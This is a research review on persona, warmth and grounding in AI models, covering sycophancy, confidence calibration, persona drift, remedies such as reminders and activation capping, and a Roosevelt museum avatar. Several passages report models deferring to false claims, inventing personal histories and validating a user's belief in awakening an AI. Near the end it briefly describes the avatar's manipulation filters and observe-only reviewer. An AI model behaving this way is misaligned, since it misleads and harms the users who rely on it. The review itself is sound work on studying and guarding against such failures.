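Despite the paper's title, warm training sometimes lowered scores on another MASK test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. After warm training on the task-matched examples, honesty scores fell from 0.50 to 0.27 for Llama, from 0.31 to 0.22 for Qwen and from 0.68 to 0.55 for DeepSeek. When Shi and colleagues instead varied the tone by subject, such as firm against false beliefs and warm for emotional support, the scores were 0.42, 0.51 and 0.62. The test has only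 125 questions, so the small difference for DeepSeek could be chance. On the old conversations, the warm models scored higher for honesty than those trained with no change of tone.

The two controls seem to conflict, since training with unchanged replies lowered accuracy and training with cold replies mostly did not. Warm and cold training used the same conversations, but on plain questions Qwen 32B lost 9.7 points after warm training and only 1.2 after cold, while Llama 70B lost 4.8 points after warm training and gained 7.1 after cold. These differences are hard to explain if the conversations alone lowered accuracy. But cold training is not a neutral baseline, because concise, direct replies may themselves improve accuracy and so hide some of the harm caused by the training.

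The no-tone control comes closer to neutral, but its replies came straight from ChatGPT, while the warm ones had been rewritten by a model, and the rewriting may have changed more than their warmth. Shi and colleagues also used smaller models and about ten times as many conversations, and they turned TruthfulQA and MedQA into multiple-choice tests, where a warm model has little room to soften a correction.

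The cold control is the better evidence for larger models, and it suggests that a warm tone caused some of their errors. The no-tone control gives good reason to doubt that warmth explains the whole difference between a warm model and its original, particularly in a small model. Training the same models on unchanged, warm and cold replies would settle much of the dispute, but neither group did that.

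Both studies give reason not to use a warm tone for everything. In Shi and colleagues' tests of prompts, a general instruction to be warm cut GPT-4o mini's TriviaQA score from 0.73 to 0.62. A prompt that asked for warmth about feelings and directness about facts gave the highest score. Ada could sympathise with a patient's fear of needles in one sentence and give the leaflet's advice plainly in the next.

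### Deferring to the user or to the document

The warmth experiments tested models without giving them any documents. They show that training for tone can change what a model answers from memory, but not whether a warm assistant would misreport a leaflet in its prompt. A leaflet might help a great deal, since the model would no longer have to recall the answer. But the prompt may also contain a patient's mistaken belief, and a model that gives that belief too much weight could ignore the leaflet.

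In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They then added a claim for a wrong answer and varied where it came from. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, than when it came from the user. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. The models behaved much the same when told that only a private grader would see the reply, which is evidence against the idea that they agree mainly to please the user.

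This is encouraging for a clinic, because its assistant should prefer the leaflet to the patient's guess. But the researchers found that deference to users and deference to trusted sources rise and fall together. In a test that also included correct suggestions, Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the user's answers and 98% of those from a source described as trustworthy, while Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. Prompts that warned models against sycophancy also made them less likely to follow good sources. A developer who adds such a warning to a grounded assistant should therefore test whether it still accepts a leaflet that contradicts its training.

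A user can also sway a model by citing a source. When the user said that a lookup tool had returned an answer, most models shifted toward that answer nearly as much as when the tool returned it directly. A patient who writes "your leaflet says I can take both" might have a similar effect on Ada. It would help to label the passages from the store clearly and to check any claim about a leaflet against the leaflet itself.

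Models may be especially easy to sway when they start out unsure. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) compares answers before and after a user states a false belief. With reasoning turned on, 56.1% of Qwen's initially uncertain answers changed to the wrong answer the user had suggested, as did 39.8% of Doubao's. A grounded assistant should remain uncertain about questions the leaflets don't cover, so a test should include patients who suggest their own answers to those questions.

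Measured rates of sycophancy depend heavily on what researchers count. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of medical and mathematical questions in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%.

### Believers and fact-checkers

The closest test with real sources involved assistants that search the web. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, October 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims from fact-checkers' articles. The claims covered health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. The simulated user wanted to verify the claim in half of the conversations, and believed it and wanted confirmation in the other half.

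The researchers rated the websites each assistant cited, then had a Llama model split the answers into factual statements and judge whether the cited pages supported them. Each cell gives the result for the fact-checker first and the believer second.

| Assistant | Citations to unreliable sites | Statements with support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8% / 2.7% | 83.2% / 82.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.9% / 2.2% | 84.3% / 84.8% |
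| Perplexity | 0.8% / 0.6% | 86.1% / 86.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 1.0% / 1.1% | 73.5% / 74.6% |

The user's belief made almost no difference to how well the sources supported the answers. GPT-4o cited unreliable sites somewhat more often for believers, but the margins of error overlap. The topic mattered more. GPT-4o's share of unreliable sites was 4.6% for claims about the war in Ukraine and 1.3% for health claims. The sites it cited on Ukraine included Russian propaganda sites.

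The study did not score whether the assistant told the believer that the claim was false. An answer can draw every sentence from a cited page and still leave the user's mistake uncorrected, by selecting the facts that fit it. The conditions were also favourable, because fact-checkers had already examined every claim, and 63% to 90% of conversations, depending on the assistant, cited at least one fact-checking site. No fact-check exists for a patient's private theory about a medicine. The assistants also used their ordinary tone, so the effect of a warm tone in this setting is still unknown.

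A warm tone could lead an assistant to omit important facts. If a leaflet advises patients to get help at once for a swollen face, Ada might leave that out to avoid frightening somebody who is already upset. The leaflet would still support every sentence in her answer, so her support rate would be 100%. A fair test of a warm assistant therefore needs to list the facts each answer must include, as well as check the ones it does include.

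### Measuring whether the wording is too certain

Tone also conveys how sure the speaker is. "The injection works" expresses more certainty than "the injection may work." Measuring whether that certainty is warranted requires a score for how certain a sentence sounds and a benchmark to compare it with.

One comparison is with the model's own confidence, which researchers can estimate from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives a formula for an answer of L sentences:

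score = 1 − (1 ÷ L) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is how certain a sentence sounds to people, and confidence is how certain the model is of it, both from 0 to 1. The score is 1 minus the average gap between them. If Ada writes three sentences, each with a decisiveness of 0.9, and the model's confidence in them is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8, even though the third sentence is badly overstated. A clinic should therefore look at the largest gap as well as the average.

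A model that sounds exactly as confident as it is can get a perfect score on this measure and still be wrong. Calibration usually means that confidence matches accuracy, so about 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model calls 80% certain are correct. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against confusing calibration with association. A model that claims 95% certainty on questions it gets right 70% of the time, and 85% on those it gets right half the time, is rightly more confident about the first group but overconfident about both. Stated confidence scores often cluster near 9 or 10 out of 10, so they are little use for fine distinctions, and asking a model to report its internal probabilities doesn't reliably fix this.

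A grounded assistant's wording should be checked against the passage to see whether it goes further than the passage does, which requires a checker that reads the two together. Neither comparison is quite right for this, because Ada's model may be confident, and correct, that flu viruses change from year to year even though no leaflet mentions it.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that phrases such as "probably" were better calibrated than percentages stated by the model, but the confidence people read into these phrases differed from the models' own confidence. Calibration was best in English, so a clinic with patients who speak other languages should test those languages separately.

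### Confident personas

An expert role can raise a model's confidence without improving its answers. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o and Claude 3 gave much higher confidence estimates for expert personas than for laypeople, while their accuracy stayed about the same. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), most models were overconfident when judging the relevance of search results, and a highly neurotic persona reduced this overconfidence in every model but one. A developer who chooses a self-assured character may therefore also make the model's calibration worse.

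Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that six open models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining. Developers who have a model check its own draft could likewise present the draft as someone else's.

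### One sentence at three levels of certainty

In an invented example, the clinic's side-effects leaflet reports a small survey in which 22 of 40 patients said a cold pack eased their sore arm. Ada can turn this into advice in at least three ways. The marker words come from *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment on tone and trust.

| Tone | Ada's sentence | Does the leaflet support it? |
|---|---|---|
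| Confident | A cold pack will definitely ease your sore arm. | No, 18 of the 40 patients did not report relief |
| Neutral | A cold pack is likely to ease your sore arm. | Barely, since 55% reported relief and soreness fades in a day or two anyway |
| Hedged | A cold pack may ease your sore arm. | Yes |

All three sentences can cite the same leaflet. It is real and discusses cold packs and sore arms, so a patient who glances at it will probably be satisfied. But neither that citation nor a second link to the same survey justifies "definitely" in the first sentence, which has to be reworded to match the evidence.

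A strict checker should reject the confident version if it keeps the word "definitely" when restating the sentence as a plain fact. Looking for words like "definitely" is not enough for a persona, because "Pop a cold pack on it and you'll be right as rain" contains none of them but is as strong a promise as the confident version.

### What certainty does to readers

An assistant's apparent competence affects people's trust in it more than its warmth does. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 58 people talk to versions of a chatbot with three levels of warmth and three of competence. Trust rose by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale from the lowest to the highest level of competence, but by only 0.6 points from the lowest to the highest level of warmth. The prompts changed the content of the replies as well as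 their tone, so the participants may have been right to distrust the least competent version.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated how strongly they believed a statement before and after reading an AI's response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses strengthened or weakened people's beliefs but were less likely to make them change sides. People sometimes went against the AI, often because they had misread its position, and they were more likely to do so when its tone was unsure. The detailed responses contained more citations, facts and statistics, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the citations. Still, the result is a reason to worry about the middle row of the table, where a moderate tone and a citation make a weak finding look well established.

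Hedging everything would not solve the problem. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which hedged answers lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer of the AI's suggestions, but did not make their decisions more accurate. If Ada says "may" about both the vaccination days and the cold pack, patients can't tell which is in doubt. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can also raise trust when the support is weak, so adding them would not show patients which claim to doubt.

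The certainty of the wording has to vary with the evidence. Developers could store a short note on the source of each fact, such as "clinic policy" or "survey of 40 patients", and have the model set the sentence's level of certainty before it adds the persona's voice. The final check on the reply could use the same note.

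## Drift in long conversations

A patient who talks to Ada for an hour may end up with a noticeably different assistant. Researchers call this persona drift, a term they use for two opposite changes. An assistant can gradually lose its assigned character, so that Ada stops sounding like a nurse and answers like any other chatbot. An assistant without an assigned character can also gradually take one on, such as a mystic or a devoted friend.

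These two kinds of drift may affect reliability differently. As the Ada persona fades, the assistant may talk less about her invented nursing career, which would be an improvement. But it may also lose the rest of its prompt, including the rule to answer only from the leaflets, and an assistant whose Darwin persona fades might start mentioning Pluto. An assistant that slides into a character without a script instead has to make up that character's past and convictions.

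Studies of drift mostly measure an assistant's manner, and the main ones did not check answers against documents. So much of what follows about grounding is inference.

### Characters that fade

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. They had two copies of a Llama 2 model talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". To test one copy at a given round, they replaced the message it had received with a test question. A short program then scored the answer, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French. Across 200 conversations, the model followed its own prompt less and less as the rounds went on, and began to follow its partner's.

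Newer models influence each other too. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates between models. Claude Haiku drew other models towards its habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. A talkative patient might have a similar effect on Ada, but both studies tested models talking to each other, not to people.

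*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest test of assigned characters. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Half of the conversations were interviews about the character, and in the other half the user asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut, so only the conversation history differed.

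Style, consistency and knowledge of the character's background all declined, especially in the practical conversations. Answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's expected profile and towards that of the same model without a persona. By the last round, the character's answers contained 41% fewer of the word patterns that distinguished them from the plain model's. Even the longest conversation fitted comfortably within the models' input limits.

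Larger models also faded, but less. Ada's conversations would be mostly practical, the less favourable kind, though few patients would talk for 100 rounds, which is longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot use.

Fading had some benefits. At first, the characters followed general instructions less well than the plain models and complied with more harmful requests, but both differences shrank as the characters faded. But the researchers also give the example of a Socratic tutor that starts explaining things directly. Its explanations may be correct, but the student no longer gets the kind of teaching the developer intended. It is unknown whether a fading character also becomes more accurate, because the knowledge score measured how well answers fitted the character, not whether any source supported them.

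### Assistants that become someone else

*The Assistant Axis* uses the model's internal activity to measure the opposite movement. For each role, the researchers averaged this activity over the model's answers in that role to get one vector. They then subtracted the average of these role vectors from the average for the default assistant. The result is a direction, called the axis, and a new answer's position along it shows how closely the model's activity resembles that of the default assistant.

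Another AI model played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The three tested models stayed close to their default persona in coding and writing conversations, and drifted furthest from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Messages that revealed emotional distress or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature caused the most drift.

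This movement depended on what the user said as well as on the conversation's length. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. In one conversation, Qwen began as a broker of insider-trading tips and returned to the default range after the user asked ordinary how-to questions. So a patient who turns from fears about illness to the clinic's opening hours may unintentionally bring the assistant back to its default range.

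In the experiment that most clearly connects drift with unsupported claims, the researchers pushed the model's activity away from the assistant end of the axis. Qwen, playing an economist, then claimed to have been born in São Paulo. As a debugger, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed "over a decade of experience". Without the push, it gave its real name or maker in both roles. Movement along the axis can therefore cause a model to invent a personal history, though an artificial push may be stronger than any shift that occurs in conversation.

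In a simulated conversation without any push, Qwen told a user who believed they were awakening an AI that they were "touching the edges of something real". The user had just said their family was worried. The experiments used simulated users and three open models, none of them at the frontier even then, so they can't show how often this happens to real people.

Drift also occurs in coding sessions. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real work sessions, most of them programming, with AI agents that read and edit files. They copied each session at several points, asked each copy an unrelated question and then discarded it, leaving the original undisturbed. A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no favourite programming language, but choose Python after a long session.

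The researchers tried one session on 23 models and compared its effect with that of meaningless text of the same length. In 17 models, the usual assistant manner weakened by at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The change hardly appeared when the question was purely factual. That is mildly reassuring for a clinic, although the score measured manner, not accuracy.

Across all sessions, the shift was already present at the first check and did not grow, so "drift" is a slightly misleading name for it. Five judge models disagreed about whether the average shift was positive or negative, but they agreed better on which models shifted more. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. These results do not strongly contradict *The Assistant Axis*, because naming a favourite language is a small change, and one study measured wording while the other measured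 internal activity.

### How drift could weaken grounding

Drift could make an assistant less faithful to its documents in at least three ways, and researchers have tested only parts of each.

| Possible link | What tests have found | What is still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt loses influence | Models follow instructions on language, format or character less well as a conversation goes on | A rule to answer only from documents fades too |
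| Unsupported statements become context | Models repeat wrong references from their first answers | The first mistake causes the later one, and a persona's inventions spread in the same way |
| Retrieved passages compete with the history | Models often miss an answer that lies among distracting passages | A long conversation distracts them similarly |

Li and colleagues hypothesized that chatbots drift because the system prompt receives less attention as a conversation goes on. Attention is the weight a language model gives each earlier token when it generates the next one, and the weights add up to 1. In a small Llama 2 model, the share on the system prompt stayed roughly level within an answer but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The researchers observed this drop alongside drift but did not show that it causes drift. They also wrote that drifting chatbots become more prone to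 hallucination, but did not test this.

The second link has better evidence. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models difficult questions about law, research, medicine and coding, then two follow-up questions that another model wrote in response to the conversation. The models had to cite sources, except in coding. A claim counted as hallucinated if its reference was wrong or the source did not support it. For the subjects with citations, the hallucination rate rose over the three turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later.

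The researchers argue that models build on their own mistakes. That is plausible, but a model may also repeat a false reference because its training makes that reference likely each time. Follow-up questions may also be harder, since they tend to require more detail. In coding, the rate fell over the turns, apparently because the user's requests became narrower. The models had no personas, but unsupported details also accumulated over several turns in the earlier comparison of requests with and without a role.

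The closest evidence for the third link is Indira Saravanan and Fraser's finding that small models often missed an answer surrounded by distracting passages. A patient's account of last year's illness might distract a model in the same way, but nobody seems to have measured how much a retrieved leaflet influences a model's answers on the fortieth turn compared with the first.

A developer could test all three links with fairly little work. They could take one long conversation with Ada, cut it at ten points and ask the same question after each cut, always supplying the same leaflet. A falling support rate would mean that grounding had weakened. Repeating the test with filler text of the same length would separate the effect of the conversation's content from that of its length. Repeating it with Ada's earlier mistakes corrected would show how many later errors those mistakes had caused.

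### Repeating the instructions

The obvious remedy when a prompt loses its influence is to repeat it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested when to give reminders and what they should say. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with high or moderate ADHD symptoms telling a friend about the school day. The study, published in September 2026, covered 1,200 conversations. Each had 28 turns, 14 of them spoken by the student.

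After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a questionnaire with a maximum of 54 points. In some conversations, the software sent an extra message after the second, fourth and sixth checks. In others, it sent one only when the score had moved far enough from its starting point. The last column shows how much more slowly the score fell after the second check than without any message.

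| Extra message | When | First score | Last score | Slower decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Correction of specific behaviour | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

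No method stopped the decline. Sending messages only after drift appeared had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule, and it did not reduce the number of messages. The content of the messages mattered more than their timing. In the most successful version, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with the first ratings and wrote a correction, such as an instruction to show more restlessness. Part of this success may be circular, because the same questionnaire guided the corrections and scored the results.

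Each reminder was visible to the model for only one reply, and its effect did not last. When the full persona was sent on a fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points between checks if a reminder came in between, and fell by an average of 5.2 if none did. The 5.2-point drop includes the steep fall at the start, before any reminders. Even so, it suggests that developers who rely on a reminder should include it in the model's input for every reply, which is easy when software already assembles that input.

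A reminder that repeats "you are an experienced nurse" may preserve Ada's manner but also encourage stories about her career. Leins and colleagues point out that a stable persona can be consistently wrong. It would be safer to repeat the rule about the leaflets, the short list of true facts about Ada, and a line about her tone. Correcting specific behaviour could also work for grounding. If a checker found that her last answer contained a figure with no source, the software could tell the model to withdraw it.

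Ding and colleagues tried a single short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI assistant without preferences and showed it how to answer briefly. This restored the usual manner in nearly all the models. However, repeating ordinary instructions worked equally well on the same questions, as did a reminder with no mention of identity on some formatting tasks. The benefit may come from almost any fresh, clear instruction. This wording would also be wrong for Ada, since it would remove the character along with the drift.

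### A pilot of periodic "grounding"

In *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, a small study in the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Liu, Zheng and colleagues examined how far chatbots confirm unsupported beliefs. The study appears at first to test grounding directly. They invented nine personas as stress tests and ran a 12-turn conversation with each under three conditions, for a total of 27 conversations. The conditions were "periodic grounding", a single safety framing, and no intervention.

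Grounding here means inserting a prompt during the conversation; the abstract mentions no source documents like Ada's leaflets. Two GPT models scored how strongly each conversation confirmed the unsupported belief, on a scale from −1 to 4. Periodic grounding scored 0.55 points lower than no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73), but only 0.03 points lower than the single framing (interval −0.20 to 0.18). The pilot gives no evidence that repeating the prompt is better than one good instruction at the start, though it is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

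The p-value for the main comparison, across nine personas, is 0.0078. The test uses all 2⁹ = 512 combinations of directions the nine differences could have taken. The reported value equals 4/512, close to the smallest possible p-value of 2/512. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference among these nine, but nine invented personas can't represent the range of people who use a chatbot.

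The judges may also have recognised the conditions. The researchers removed the intervention prompts before scoring, but a simple classifier could still identify the condition from the chatbot's wording 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. They present the study as a pilot and do not claim that the method is ready for use. The conference also lists the study as *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, with an identical abstract, so the second listing is not additional evidence.

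### Searching again and starting afresh

A reminder to use the evidence helps only if the evidence is still in the model's context, and in Handa and Azad's tests earlier passages dropped out. Searching again on every factual turn puts the leaflet back in Ada's context, close to the question. She can then also correct an earlier mistake, provided the software instructs the model to prefer the leaflet to its own previous answer.

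Fan and colleagues found that web search roughly halved the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5, from 60.0% to 30.2%. On medical guidelines, the rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning improved less on those guidelines, from 74.0% to 48.8%. Search was much better at preventing false references than at making claims match their sources. For research questions, only 6.4% of GPT-5.2's claims had a bad reference when it could search, but 51.6% included content that the source did not support. These figures average over all three turns, so they show that search reduces errors in a conversation, but not whether it stops them from building up.

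The conversation history could also be searched. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest giving the model only the parts relevant to the current question, together with the persona description, but they did not test this. The approach should reduce competition between old chat and new evidence, but missing a passage could be serious if the patient mentioned an allergy in it.

A reset removes the whole history, including the mistakes. This is reasonable between unrelated questions but irritating in the middle of a consultation. As a compromise, many assistants use compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. Compaction does not reliably undo drift. Over 169 compactions in the *ContextEcho* sessions, the average shift changed by only 0.03 points.

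A summary could even make an unsupported claim harder to spot. If Ada has invented the figure that the vaccine prevents 43% of hospital admissions, a summary may record it as something the patient now knows, with no sign of where it came from. A possibly safer design, not yet tested, would keep what the patient said and record which leaflets Ada used, but leave out Ada's factual statements, which she can look up again.

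### Steering the model from inside

Developers who can access a model's internal activity have further options. Li and colleagues tried to restore the system prompt's influence directly. If the prompt receives a share π of the attention, their method, split-softmax, raises it to

new share = πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1

and shrinks all the other weights so that the total is still 1. If the prompt's share has fallen to 4% and k is 0.5, the new share is 20%. The model followed its prompt better, especially early in the conversation, whereas repeating the prompt worked better later on. Stronger settings lowered scores on a test of general knowledge.

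In this example, the share of attention on everything outside the system prompt, including any leaflet the software has placed in the conversation, drops from 96% to 80%. A grounded assistant like Ada might therefore still follow the rule to use the leaflets but give less attention to their contents. Placing the leaflet text inside the system prompt would avoid this, but the experiment did not involve documents.

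*The Assistant Axis* introduces activation capping, which acts only when the model strays. At selected layers, the software measures how far the activity h points along the axis v and compares the result with a minimum τ:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis when v has length 1. Suppose the minimum is 5. An answer at position 7 is 2 above the minimum, and the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so the software leaves it unchanged. An answer at position 2 is 3 below the minimum, so the software adds 3 × v, which moves it to 5. The researchers set the minimum near the default assistant's typical position.

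In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to bypass safety training by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversation about awakening an AI, the capped Qwen hedged and did not endorse the user's theory. They did not measure whether capping made answers more accurate or better supported by documents.

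Capping suits an assistant that is meant to have no character. It suits Ada less well, because it pulls every answer towards the default, and she is supposed to differ from the default, if only in tone. A developer could perhaps measure Ada's own typical position and set the minimum there. That would let her keep a nurse's manner but stop her from moving much further. Nobody has shown that this works, and a developer who uses a proprietary model through an API usually can't try it.

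## A museum persona grounded in an archive

The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library opened in Medora, North Dakota, on 4 July 2026. One exhibit, Talk to TR, shows a life-size Roosevelt on a video wall who answers visitors' questions aloud. The system uses a language model and an archive of Roosevelt's papers. Wang and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for Microsoft, the library's technology partner, published a detailed account of it in September. They report that it engaged close to 5,000 visitors in its first two weeks. They timed its replies but did not measure how often the archive supports what it says. The evidence on accuracy therefore comes mainly from one example in their paper and from what historians and journalists heard the avatar say.

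### Transcribing 300,000 records

The collection has about 300,000 records, including letters, manuscripts, books and photographs from many institutions. A language model transcribes each page image or describes each photograph, and adds catalogue details. The software then splits the text into passages and indexes them for search. Campfire, the library's text chat for researchers, uses the same index.

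The team tested five models for transcription on a sample of handwritten and typed documents. GPT-5 made the fewest errors, but the team chose GPT-4.1 because it was nearly as good and suited their budget and the volume of work. On average, GPT-4.1 got 13.0% of characters and 9.9% of words wrong, and every model had the most trouble with handwriting. The embeddings of GPT-4.1's transcripts were still very similar to those of the reference texts (0.944, where 1 is a perfect match), and Wang and colleagues conclude that the transcripts are good enough for retrieval.

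That is reasonable for finding a letter. Answering questions from it is harder, because a transcript that drops the word "not" may have nearly the same embedding as the original but mean the opposite.

The library's curators correct such mistakes in the Archivist App, which shows each transcript beside the page image. The app keeps the model's original version and a record of who changed what. Curators can also withdraw a faulty record from the index.

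### Records that no curator has reviewed

Wang and colleagues describe the curators' role in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They write that the avatar draws on a "curator-reviewed subset" of the collection, but also that review is "not an admission gate" and records enter the index as soon as the software has processed them. The system tracks each record's review status, so both statements could be true if the avatar's searches skipped unreviewed records. But the researchers don't describe such a filter, and Microsoft's *New AI-powered library lets people meet Theodore Roosevelt* says the avatar updates automatically as archivists add documents.

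Waiting for curators to approve 300,000 records would have kept most of the collection unavailable for years. Publishing records before review is easy to defend for Campfire, because its users can open a document and see when the transcript is wrong. Museum visitors only hear the avatar's answer, so they can't check it this way. Restricting the avatar to reviewed records would be safer, but it would leave more questions without evidence.

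The avatar's sources also include biographies and interpretive material that the library has approved. These are useful, but a biographer's guess about Roosevelt's motives can sound like Roosevelt's own account when the avatar repeats it in the first person.

### From a question to a reply

A visitor holds down a button to speak, and software transcribes the question as they talk. The language model already has a long prompt with several layers. The innermost layer describes Roosevelt's voice and values and contains rules on honesty, contested history and modern words to avoid. Other layers cover the setting, the audience (adults or children) and the output format. The prompt also includes a few sample exchanges that illustrate the right length and formality, and an instruction to give short replies to short questions. Shorter replies may also contain fewer unsupported details.

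Curators can change the wording of the prompt without reinstalling the software, but each edit needs a new round of test questions.

For every turn, the model produces the line to speak and four control fields. It sets one of these, the flag `needs_more_kb`, to request more material from the knowledge base. When it does, the software searches the archive and the model writes the reply again. Otherwise, the avatar speaks the first version. While the avatar is talking, a background search collects evidence for the next turn.

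The flag relies on the model to detect when it lacks information. A model trained on a lot of text about Roosevelt may answer without searching, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model sometimes fails to search when it should. Searching during a turn is also the main cause of delay, which gives developers a reason to discourage it.

Questions about modern life need another step, because no letter of Roosevelt's mentions electric cars. Wang and colleagues call their method Cross-Era Analogical Grounding. A second model receives the question q and chooses a theme from Roosevelt's time, one of 108 stories that the team has prepared (s), and a search query. It also writes a short note, ρ, on how the story relates to the question. The search returns letters and book excerpts, E, and the main model writes the reply:

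r = LLM(q, s, E, ρ, persona)

The software keeps track of the stories it has used so that the avatar doesn't repeat itself.

### What Roosevelt would have said about social media

In the paper's example, a visitor asks what Roosevelt thinks about social media. The second model chooses reaching the public directly as the theme and "Words Sharper Than Swords" as the story. The search finds passages on Roosevelt's use of the presidency as a "bully pulpit", and the avatar answers by comparing social media to the newspapers of his day. Wang and colleagues print a shortened version of the reply, and readers can check each part of it against the historical record.

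| Part of the reply | What the record supports |
|---|---|
| "Social media, you call it?" | Nothing to check |
| The newspapers were his "bully pulpit" | He used the phrase and courted the press, but the pulpit was the presidency |
| He spoke to the people over the heads of the party bosses | Close to a passage in his autobiography about leaders in Congress |
| A citizen with a just cause and the means can rouse the country | Probably invented in his voice |
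| Implied: he would have approved of social media | An inference from one side of his dealings with the press |

World Wide Words, a website about the origins of phrases, traces "bully pulpit" to a 1909 magazine article by Lyman Abbott. Abbott recalled Roosevelt reading a draft message to visitors and remarking that critics would call it preaching, "but I have got such a bully pulpit!" Roosevelt was referring to the presidency, which the reply has merged with the newspapers that carried his words.

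The line about party bosses has better support. In a chapter of his autobiography posted on the website Teaching American History, Roosevelt writes that he got results by appealing "over the heads of the Senate and House leaders to the people". Not every party boss sits in Congress, but a fair judge would probably accept the paraphrase.

The approval is the weakest part because it depends on which story the second model happened to select. Roosevelt could also be severe about the press. The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's web page *The Bully Pulpit* also covers his speech about muckrakers, the investigative journalists of the time, whom he considered indispensable only if they knew when to stop. According to the catalogue summary of *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Lyman Abbott* (1906), he regarded writers at the magazine *Cosmopolitan* as enemies of genuine reform. A reply built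 on these sources could have him deplore social media with just as much support for each sentence, and a checker that compares sentences with documents would pass both replies.

Wang and colleagues say that the avatar handles the topic without naming any technology from after Roosevelt's death, but its reply begins by naming social media. Repeating the visitor's term is harmless, but anyone counting anachronisms would need a rule for whether to include such repetitions.

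### Speed before checking

Over one period, visitors pressed and released the button 653 times. The avatar completed an answer in 457 of these turns, and visitors cut off another 156 by pressing again. The avatar asked the visitor to repeat themselves in 20 turns, and the remaining 20 timed out. For completed answers, the delay between releasing the button and hearing speech averaged 2.80 seconds, with a median of 2.55 and a maximum of 7.14. Of these answers, 97% began within five seconds.

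Those figures exclude turns that visitors interrupted, some of them perhaps because they were tired of waiting. The avatar can also fill a gap with a stored stock phrase. In *A Bull Moose Amid the Bison*, the Washington Free Beacon's August review of the library, a girl asks whether Roosevelt ever met a tiger and hears "Hmm. Okay. One minute." before the answer. If such phrases count as speech, visitors waited longer for the actual answer than the averages suggest.

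The team achieved this speed partly by never letting a safety check hold up a reply. There are three checks:

- A list of word patterns screens each question for threats and attempts to manipulate the model. A match changes the instructions for the next turn.
- A small model classifies the question in the background. If it hasn't finished in time, the avatar answers anyway.
- Another model reviews the reply while the avatar is speaking it. By default it only observes, though the library can set it to revise or block.

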